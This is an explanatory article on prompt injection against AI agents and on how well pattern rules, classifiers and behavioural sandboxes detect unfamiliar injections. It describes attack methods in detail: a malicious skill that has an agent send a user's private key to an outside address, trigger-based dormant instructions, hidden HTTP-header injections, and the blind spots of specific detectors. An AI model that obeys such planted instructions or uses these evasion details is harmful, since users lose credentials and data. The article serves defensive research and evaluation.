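# Zero-day prompt injection and whether behavioural sandboxes can catch it

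## Prompt injection, signatures and sandboxes

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, and the model acts on them as though they came from the user. The term dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. When language models only answered questions, a successful injection produced a bad answer. Models now send email, browse the web and run commands on people's computers, so an injection can lead to theft.

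Many defences scan incoming text for similarities to known attacks, so they work poorly against attacks unlike any seen before. Some defenders have therefore borrowed a method from computer virus research. They run the suspect content in an isolated environment and judge what happens there.

### How an agent reads

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a command line. It works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into six steps. Two are optional (looking things up in a database, and reasoning in writing before acting). In the other four, the agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request; the model writes a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to give it); ordinary software executes the call; and the result, called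 the tool output, goes back to the model, which writes the next call. For example, an agent summarising the morning's email calls the mail tool and gets the messages back as text.

The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. Markers in the sequence label each stretch as system text, user text or tool output, and developers train models to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. Nothing outside the model enforces the labels. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, and the database will then never execute the data, whatever it contains. A language model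 has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence that role labels only weakly determine which role a model assigns to text. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, the role it assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text under five different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took text in the style of user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. If the label determined the role, the "user" reading should have fallen to about zero. Across four models it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the "tool" reading never exceeded 20%.

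The same reading predicted how often an agent obeyed a hidden command. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file away. They kept the command the same but varied the framing around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism remains an inference for larger ones. In another of their tests, plain planted commands succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the current models tested, though a more elaborate attack raised success to between 56% and 70%.

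It remains unsettled how far improvements to models could close the gap. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same vector space without an enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not cover other designs. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested one such design, with system text, user text and replies in separate streams, on two small models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. Without any security training, these models resisted injection better than single-stream models trained on the same data. It is unknown whether this result carries over to large commercial agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide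 Application Security Project, still described the problem as unsolved at a 2026 conference.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and agent skills

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the system, usually to get around its restrictions. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants instructions in content that an agent will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form shortly after chatbots began to search the web, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. In David C's example, a job candidate hides text in a CV asking for approval, and the recruiter's scoring system treats it as an instruction. Some researchers, including Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, drop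 the distinction. The distinction matters for detection because the victim of an indirect injection is the user, who may never see the injected text.

Emails and web pages are familiar carriers of prompt injection. A newer carrier is the agent skill, an installable folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, that marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills, and that the major marketplaces don't require a security review. According to the format's documentation (Agent Skills, *What are skills*), an agent loads a skill in three steps. At start-up, it reads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description,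 it reads the full instruction file. It then follows the instructions, opening further files or running the bundled scripts as needed.

A malicious instruction planted in an email arrives as data, and the attack works only if the model mistakes it for a command. An attack through a skill doesn't depend on that mistake. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that an agent typically treats every line of a skill as an instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions hidden in data has nothing to detect. A skill file can also be long and refer to other files, which makes it hard for a person to check.

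A malicious software package usually runs when somebody installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent is doing the user's task. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes how this gives the attacker cover, because reading credentials looks like setting up a login and collecting files looks like synchronising context. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 confirmed malicious skills and found 532 of their 632 vulnerabilities (84.2%) in the instruction file, which is written in plain language. The harmful logic may also be split across files. *MalSkills* (2026) notes that the instructions can call for sensitive information, a script can fetch it, and a configuration file can hold the address it goes to.

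Attackers already use skills at scale. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace. They also cite a campaign that ran through July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. It collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

### A skill that takes a key

Suppose a user downloads a skill for converting documents and asks an agent to convert a file with it. The attack then runs as follows.

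1. The request matches the skill's description, so the agent loads the skill's instructions.
2. Among the ordinary conversion steps is one line that tells the agent to read a private key file on the user's computer and send its contents to an outside address.
3. The agent does so, as one more step of the job.
4. The agent converts the document and reports that it has finished.

A private key is a secret that a computer uses to prove its owner's identity to other machines, and anyone with a copy can log in as the owner. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSpy* that agents typically act with their user's privileges. A user may read their own key, so the operating system has no reason to block step 3.

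The user is unlikely to notice either, because the document comes out as requested. If the planted line has the agent run a script inside the skill, the agent's log shows only a single command, not which files the script opened or which addresses it contacted. Bühler and colleagues built their system to address this gap by recording what happens at the operating system level.

A defender can read the line in the skill before anyone installs it. But they can observe the key file being opened and the connection to the outside address only once something runs.

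### Signatures, zero-days and sandboxes

Virus scanners have long used signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes, a file name or the address of a server that criminals have used. A detector looks for these patterns in new input. The check is fast, and a match is easy to explain. Scanners for agent skills have adopted the same method. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine of them: five rely on fixed rules alone, three combine rules with a language model's verdict, and one uses only a language model. One typical rule fires when the name of a download command and a web address appear on the same line.

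Signature matching is limited because its list of patterns is finite. In the key example, a signature could match the usual location of the key file, or the outside address if it had appeared in an earlier attack. If the address is new and the wording unfamiliar, there may be nothing to match. The problem is worse for natural language than for program code because there is no practical limit to the ways a request can be phrased. For this reason, David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

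In the software industry, a "zero-day" is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. No patch exists to stop an attack that uses such a flaw. Often no signature matches the attack either, but if an attacker uses the flaw to deliver a known virus, a scanner may still recognise the virus. The term needs a different meaning for prompt injection, because the underlying weakness has been public since 2022.

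A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. People use the word for two distinct purposes.

One job of a sandbox is confinement, which means withholding resources so that a harmful program can do little harm. In its strictest mode, the Linux facility seccomp lets a program do almost nothing except read and write files it has already opened, and exit. Confinement of this kind is a form of containment, meaning limits on what an agent can do that hold whether or not anyone recognises an attack. When Schmotz and colleagues tried a malicious skill in Claude's web interface, the upload failed because the environment allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers, the services that deliver software components. Nothing had recognised the skill as an attack, and the researchers then found a route that the network rule did not cover.

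The defender's other job is to run the suspect item on purpose, record what it does, and reach a verdict from the record, which security researchers call detonation. The practice is older than agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) traces it through Hulk, a system that ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Both had to supply input to make the items act. Hulk presented the extensions with web pages that adapted to what each one looked for. SkillExplorer interacted with the voice skills using synthetic sentences and compared the data they requested with their declared policies. An agent skill likewise needs an agent and a task before it does anything.

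To catch injections, a behavioural sandbox watches what the agent does. It also needs some confinement, or the test itself would cause the theft, but confinement can hide the behaviour the sandbox is meant to record. If the sandbox holds no key file, the converter skill's planted line fails, and the record may show little more than an error. A defender who wants a verdict therefore leaves a fake key in place and lets the agent try to send it. This approach is useful against new attacks because the key still has to leave the machine, however unfamiliar the wording of the planted line.

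### Three rates

Claims about detectors rest mainly on two figures. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Either figure means little without the other, since a detector that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

Ji and colleagues report rates of 97% and 2% for their sandbox on a benchmark of malicious skills. Suppose a detector kept those rates on a marketplace of 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious (an invented proportion).

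| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless skills | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The detector raises 295 alarms, and 198 of them, about two in three, concern harmless skills. It flags only 2% of harmless skills, but these outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so most alarms are false. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes false positives as blocking legitimate skills and frustrating users, while a missed attack leaves the agent exposed.

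The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached, which here means the key arrives at the outside address. It depends on the agent as well as the detector, because an agent may ignore a planted line that the detector missed. If the agent would carry out the theft for 60 of the 100 malicious skills without a detector, the rate is 60%. Blocking every skill the detector flags leaves three malicious skills, and if the agent obeys two of them, the rate falls to 2 in 100, or 2%. Counting only the skills that passed the detector would give 2 in 3, or 67%, so readers need the denominator to interpret a published rate.

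Even a 2% attack success rate is a risk when the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about a 64% chance of at least one success.

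## What makes an injection new to a detector

The term "zero-day" fits prompt injection only loosely, because the underlying weakness is public and no vendor has a patch for it. In a post for the NCSC, David C compares the weakness to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him as saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

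New attacks keep appearing that exploit an existing flaw but change the pattern a detector could recognise. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all by exploiting the same flaw. Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

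### Newness depends on the detector

A zero-day injection is an injection of a kind absent from everything a detector's builders used to build or tune the detector. That material includes the training examples, the attacks that inspired any hand-written rules, and the examples used to set the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. An injection published a year ago is still new to a detector until the builders add something like it to that material.

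Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, show how much training data can affect what a detector catches. They studied trigger-based injections, planted instructions that stay dormant until a later event, such as an ordinary remark by the user. They set two existing text classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, to flag about 1% of harmless documents. Prompt Guard 2 then caught 52.7% of the trigger-based injections, and PIGuard caught 40.5%. Retraining both on injections of this kind, without changing their design, raised the figures to 87.8% and 89.5%. The test attacks came from the same generator as the new training examples, so the higher figures are for injections that were no longer new to the classifiers.

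It is harder to tell which attacks are new to a detector that uses a large language model to identify them. The model was trained on a large amount of public text, probably including articles about prompt injection, and outsiders rarely know exactly which text. A tester can be fairly confident that an attack is new to the model only if it appeared after the developers finished collecting training data. Even then, the attack may closely resemble an older one.

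### Five ways to be new

Suppose someone plants an instruction on a recipe website for any AI assistant that summarises the page to include the word "pineapple", and a detector's builders have already seen this injection. The table below changes one thing about the injection at a time.

| What is new | Harmless example | Detector it troubles most |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The line makes the same request as a riddle, or in Welsh | Signatures and other rules that match phrases |
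| Carrier or format | The line sits in a calendar invitation, or is in Morse code | Classifiers trained on one kind of document, and detectors that read only visible text |
| Delivery | Two pages each hold half of the request, or the line tells the assistant to wait until the user mentions dinner | Detectors that judge each item once, on its own |
| Goal | The line asks the assistant to leave out the cooking time | Classifiers that associate attacks with particular aims |
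| Effect on the system | The line asks the assistant to set a kitchen timer | Behavioural detectors that don't record timers or have no rule about them |

A real attack can be new in several of these ways at once. A change of carrier alone can disrupt a text detector. When Szczepaniak and colleagues moved from short documents to the structured tool outputs that an agent receives, PIGuard flagged only 1.2% of the malicious items, at roughly the same false-positive setting as before. A third detector, PIShield, improved instead, from flagging 13.4% of malicious documents to 56.6% of malicious tool outputs. The two tests count different units, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that the effect of a new carrier can be hard to predict.

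A new delivery method can defeat defences inside the agent as well as detectors in front of it. Across seven models, the same researchers found that agents carried out an average of 2.4% of plain planted commands, but 16.5% of the same requests when they were tied to a trigger. They also tested a model whose developers had trained it to ignore commands in tool output. It carried out none of the plain commands but 11.8% of the trigger-based ones, always after the trigger arrived. By then, the planted instruction was part of the conversation history, which the model had learned to trust.

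An injection's goal is what the attacker wants, and its effect is what the agent does to the system along the way. Szczepaniak and colleagues sorted their attacks into nine goals and listed the tool calls that would count as success for each. Data theft, mass phishing and email interception could all succeed through the same email-sending call. A detector that flags unexpected outgoing email could therefore catch all three, even if its builders had considered only data theft.

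### What a behavioural detector should notice

In the private-key example, a behavioural sandbox records the same opened file and outgoing connection whether the planted line is in English or Welsh, and whether it arrived in a skill or an email. New wording or a new carrier should therefore not change the verdict.

This assumes that the agent in the sandbox obeys the planted instruction. Ye and colleagues found that compliance depends heavily on how a command is framed, so wording can still determine whether there is anything to record. A new delivery method can also leave nothing to record if the test ends before the trigger arrives.

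A behavioural detector is most vulnerable to injections with new effects. A new goal matters less, as long as the attacker reaches it through effects the sandbox already covers. The detector's builders choose which events to record, such as opened files and network connections, and which of these to treat as harmful. Suppose a planted line makes an assistant recommend one restaurant over another. Only the wording of the answer changes, so a sandbox that records system calls may record nothing different from a normal run. The builders could record the answer too, but they would then need a way to judge text, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

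Behavioural detection thus still depends on its builders having anticipated the effects of an attack. The case for it is that effects are easier to anticipate than wording, since there are far fewer ways to get a key file off a computer than to word the instruction to do so.

### Six ways to test a detector

Builders can imitate unfamiliar attacks by withholding some of their examples during development. What they withhold determines what kind of newness the test covers.

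| Test | What the detector faces | Newness covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Examples withheld at random from the same collection | None of the five kinds, except by accident |
| Held-out wording | Phrases and sentence patterns absent from training | Wording |
| Held-out attack family | A type of attack absent from training | Whatever distinguishes that family, such as its delivery or goal |
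| Held-out dataset | Attacks, and often harmless texts, from a separate source | Usually wording and format, sometimes carrier and goal |
| Attacks collected later | Attacks found after development ended | Whatever attackers changed in the meantime |
| Adaptive attack | Attacks revised against this particular detector | Whichever kind the attacker finds most useful |

No test in this list is specifically for new effects. A sandbox's builders could cover them by defining attack families by effect. For example, they could set aside every attack that deletes files and write their rules without looking at those attacks.

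A random split is a weak test because the test examples share incidental features with the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could therefore do well on those by recognising the source of a text, for instance by learning that anything formatted like a company email is harmless. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time.

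Fomin then compared a random split with a test that left out one whole dataset at a time. The AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, fell from 0.996 to 0.912. This means the detector ranked about 4 in 1,000 such pairs wrongly on the random split and about 88 in 1,000 when the dataset was unfamiliar. Several standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training source failed to close the gap.

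When a detector is tested on an attack family left out of its training, the result depends on what that family has in common with the others. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector called AdvGuard on four attack families, leaving each out of training in turn. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false positives. However, all four families try to make a model reveal its developer's standing instructions, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. AdvGuard could have learned to recognise that goal or that pool, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would catch an injection with a different goal, such as sending an email.

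A held-out dataset removes more of these shared features. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trained detectors on three public collections and tested them on three fixed sets from elsewhere. It used public data partly to keep the researchers' own assumptions about attack phrasing out of the test. One test set paired attacks with harmless prompts that resemble them, which makes false positives more likely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the standard datasets as covering different parts of the problem, such as direct injections or instructions embedded in documents, so success on one held-out dataset may not carry over to another. A held-out dataset also differs from the training data in several ways at once, so a failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

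Detectors can also wrongly flag unfamiliar harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with a near-perfect score on withheld examples still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They chose these prompts to provoke false positives, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

Attacks collected later have the advantage that real attackers chose what to change. But a collection can include only attacks that somebody noticed, and if existing detectors found them, it will lack the most unfamiliar ones.

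In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for the detector's mistakes, so the detector's average performance on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how well it will hold up. If a detector catches 99 attacks out of 100, an attacker who finds the one that gets through can use it every time. According to SC Media, human attackers got past all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A detector that passes an adaptive test would still need the other tests, because an adaptive test doesn't measure how often the detector flags unfamiliar harmless documents.

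### DeFuse and the 88% figure

DeFuse is a text detector that Szczepaniak and colleagues built for trigger-based injections. It splits a document into overlapping 15-word windows, with a new one starting every five words. It converts each window into a list of numbers that reflects how its words are typically used, and a simple classifier turns that list into a score. The document's score is the highest window score, so the harmless text in a long email doesn't dilute the score of one planted sentence. Scoring a short document takes about a millisecond.

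No existing dataset contained trigger-based injections, so the researchers wrote a program to generate them. It combines parts from five pools: 32 sentence patterns, about 89 optional opening phrases, 10 conditional expressions, 24 triggers and 104 malicious requests covering nine goals. Even without the opening phrases, the parts can be combined in almost 800,000 ways.

The researchers tested DeFuse on unseen injections in ten rounds. In each, they split all five pools, using 70% of the parts to generate training attacks and the other 30% for test attacks. They removed any overlapping phrases, planted each test attack in the middle of a 100-word email extract, and set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless training emails. On average, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the unseen attacks and flagged 4.7% of the harmless emails.

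This test holds out only the wording of the attacks. DeFuse had trained only on trigger-based delivery, so that wasn't new to it, and the researchers acknowledge that the goals weren't new either. The 104 requests cover nine goals, about 11 or 12 requests each, so a random split will usually put examples of each goal in both the training and test sets. A test attack might request a data theft in unfamiliar words, but DeFuse had already trained on other requests to steal data.

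Even new wording seems to have made detection harder. DeFuse caught 99.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a test that used the same generator as the training data but removed repeated requests. The tests also differed in their documents and amount of training data, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Some evidence suggests that new goals would be even harder to detect. The researchers report that the ranking of retrained detectors "inverts" when they leave out one goal at a time, which suggests that high scores on familiar goals don't carry over to new ones. They also haven't tested DeFuse against an attacker who rephrases the condition to avoid detection. The 88.0% figure is therefore best read as a detection rate for new phrasings of a known kind of attack.

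DeFuse also has trouble with harmless documents that are longer than the emails used to set its threshold. It flags a document if any one window scores too high, so each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If each window has a false-positive probability *p*, and the windows are independent, a document with *N* windows has a false-positive probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1%, this gives about 17% for a 100-word email with 18 windows, and 98% for a 2,000-word document with about 400. In practice, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of harmless full-length Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of harmless government reports when its threshold was set on emails. The researchers recommend adjusting the threshold for length.

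### Injections found on the web

Most of the attacks in these tests came from researchers. To find out what injections other people were planting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, and published its findings in April 2026. It first searched for well-known injection phrases, which mostly turned up harmless material, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

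Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text instructing an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners gave assistants guidance on how to summarise a page, tried to get their business recommended, or tried to drive AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete files from the user's machine. Google judged these attacks unsophisticated and found little sign that attackers had adopted the data-theft techniques researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute numbers.

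The study can't show how common zero-day injections are. It began with known phrases, so an injection with unfamiliar wording would never have reached Gemini or the human reviewers. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon signatures. The archive also excludes private email and most social media. The campaigns using malicious agent skills suggest that attackers may be more capable elsewhere.

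Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also studied injections in web content. According to trackr.live's account of the study, 51.2% of the injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. A detector that reads only the displayed page would miss all of these. The sample included pages already selected for signs of injection, so the percentage doesn't describe the web as a whole.

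Researchers continue to find less familiar attacks in commercial products. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported that Salt Labs had used an unusual encoding to get an emailed instruction past the checks of an agent called Manus. The agent warned the user only after running the instruction, and it has since received a fix.

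## How text detectors perform on unfamiliar injections

A text detector usually sits between an agent and its tools and reads each tool output before the agent does. If it flags an output, the surrounding software drops that output or stops the task. Some detectors are handwritten pattern rules. Others are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples to score each text. A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge by asking it whether a text contains an injection.

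All three can catch attacks that their builders never saw, but success on one collection of attacks poorly predicts success on another. One classifier catches 95% of the injections in one public collection and 2% of those in another, at the same permitted false-alarm rate.

### Pattern rules

A rule may flag text that contains a command to ignore earlier instructions or a request to send data to an outside address. Developers often write such rules as regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that allows some variation in wording.

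*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regular expressions in prompt-shield, an open-source detector that Munirathinam develops. The 8,276 attacks came from three public collections not used to design the rules. The rules caught 64.0% of 200 attacks from Open-Prompt-Injection, 55.2% of 5,968 from the vulnerability scanner Garak, and 85.2% of 2,108 from InjecAgent, a set of malicious tool outputs.

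Much of the variation comes from the kinds of attack in each collection. The rules caught about 99% of attempts to extract data and about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to abandon its instructions. Both kinds tend to contain distinctive text, such as an outside address or a stock phrase. The rules caught an average of about 37% of subtler indirect injections, where the planted line reads like an ordinary request.

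Munirathinam describes 35–45% as a ceiling for pattern matching on these subtle attacks. The range fits Open-Prompt-Injection (40%) and InjecAgent (38.8%) but not Garak, where the rules caught only 12–32% of one family of subtle attacks, and the best single result in the subtle group was 75.4%. All of these figures come from one rule set. Broader rules might catch more attacks but would probably raise more false alarms, and the test gives little idea of how many. For Open-Prompt-Injection, Munirathinam checked the rules against only eight harmless prompts, and they flagged none.

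Another rule set did far worse. Shire and Kim wrote a simple list of keywords and regular expressions for their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, and didn't adjust it after seeing the results. In the main test, it caught 3.5% of the injections and raised no false alarms. But it flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts on security-related topics, because articles and questions about attacks can contain the same vocabulary as attacks.

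Hand-built detectors can look for things other than phrases. One component of prompt-shield looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, on the theory that the attacker and the document's author write differently. It scored perfectly on a collection that Munirathinam built knowing how the component worked. Munirathinam then generated 50 business documents, 30 of them with injections in the same conversational tone as the surrounding text. The style component caught none of the 30. All the hand-built components together caught 22, and the published scores imply two false alarms among the 20 clean documents.

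### Classifiers on an agent's own inputs

A classifier splits a text into tokens, passes them through a small language model and produces a score between 0 and 1. Its builders train the model until known attacks score high and harmless examples score low. Because the model has learned how words are typically used, it can recognise a paraphrased attack that no rule matches. It also uses little enough compute to check every tool output.

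Developers usually test detectors on collections of prompts and documents, but an agent mostly reads records, lists and confirmation messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors on such text. The detectors dated from 2023 to 2026 and had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, such as changing a password and paying a bill. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attacker and saved the outputs. Liu then planted an attack at every point where AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected.

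Liu repeated the procedure with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It includes no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The third benchmark was BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

The main measure was the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that about 1% of the harmless items raised an alarm, then counted the attacks that scored above it. A low false-positive rate matters because an agent reads several outputs per task. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5, so a 1% rate per output would interrupt about 3% of tasks if false alarms were independent. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless items used in the test, which slightly favours the detectors because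 a real deployment has to choose its threshold in advance.

The table gives results for six of the fifteen. The last column shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold, before Liu adjusted it.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
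| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between those two benchmarks. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which could easily be chance with only fifteen detectors. Prismor did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, and Sheltron did the reverse.

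PIGuard's 2.1% detection rate depends on the limit on false alarms. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in that test. Some of those harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks. One of them, a plain confirmation that a password had changed, scored 1.00, so any threshold high enough to let it through would also miss every attack.

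False-positive rates carried over between the agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, but they didn't carry over from ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2, a classifier from Protect AI, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Its false positives would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. A team can measure a detector's false-positive rate before deployment, without any attacks, by running it on its own agent's outputs.

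### What the classifiers had learned from

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could check what the detector was trained on. The data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, mostly complete emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. Liu's main results used only the test half, so the attack strings were new to PIGuard. It still caught 95.1%, compared with 97.9% when Liu included both halves. The new attacks differed from the training ones in little more than wording, because they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document.

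Liu then tested the opposite case, in which PIGuard had been trained on most of the attacks but not in that setting. Its training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions as short standalone prompts, while the τ-bench test placed all 62 inside product records. PIGuard did no better on the attacks from its training data. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried a familiar attack and 55.8% of those that carried an unfamiliar one.

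Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that whether it has seen the attack strings before matters less. The comparison supports the second claim only weakly, because the unfamiliar group contained just nine attacks. One or two unusually easy attacks in that group could have hidden a modest benefit from familiarity, though a large benefit looks unlikely.

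Horizon-Labs, by contrast, did well for a text detector on attacks from unfamiliar sources, with almost no false alarms. Its builders trained it on public collections of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent, but the search could find only exact copies and may have missed close paraphrases. Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, and its detection rate was 87.9% when Liu swapped in five other AgentDojo attack templates.

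The form of the training data doesn't explain every result. Sheltron's training data also included agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, but both versions caught more than half the attacks on each agent benchmark. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble the direct injections in Prismor's training data because they openly address the model. The fifteen detectors also differ in size and design, so isolating the effect of form would require training two copies of one detector on the same attacks, one with the attacks as short prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

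A controlled experiment in *Confidently Wrong* shows that surrounding text can change a classifier's verdict. It used harmlessly worded instructions that would still redirect a model, and compared their scores alone and inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI v2's average score fell from 0.523 for the instructions alone to 0.070 inside documents. Meaningless padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so length wasn't the cause. Prompt Guard 2 scored the same instructions close to zero in both settings. It seemed to respond to harmful content, which these instructions didn't contain.

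In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model, on everyday prompts and tested it on injections written in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. It caught over 99% of the attacks in the first three fields but 43.5% in programming. A much simpler classifier that counts words and pairs of words caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, so those attacks did contain usable clues. The DistilBERT classifier also caught nearly 99% of attacks disguised by altered spelling or characters, but the same disguises appeared in its training data, so that figure doesn't measure performance on new ones.

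Changing the threshold didn't solve the false-alarm problem in PIDS-Bench. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three classifiers, and none achieved an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. F1 measures overall accuracy by combining missed attacks and false alarms. The best classifier still flagged an average of 22.6% of the harmless prompts.

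Detectors also struggled with new goals in Liu's tests. BIPIA includes injections that ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them. The next best detector caught 39%, and the others Liu compared caught at most 20%. Horizon-Labs, which led both agent benchmarks, missed most of them.

### A language model as judge

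A developer can use a language model as a judge by giving it the suspect text and a question, such as whether the text tries to make an assistant do something the user didn't request. The score can be the probability that the model's answer begins with "Yes", relative to "No". The judge needs no labelled attacks, and it can take the user's request into account. It takes more compute to run than a classifier because it is usually much larger.

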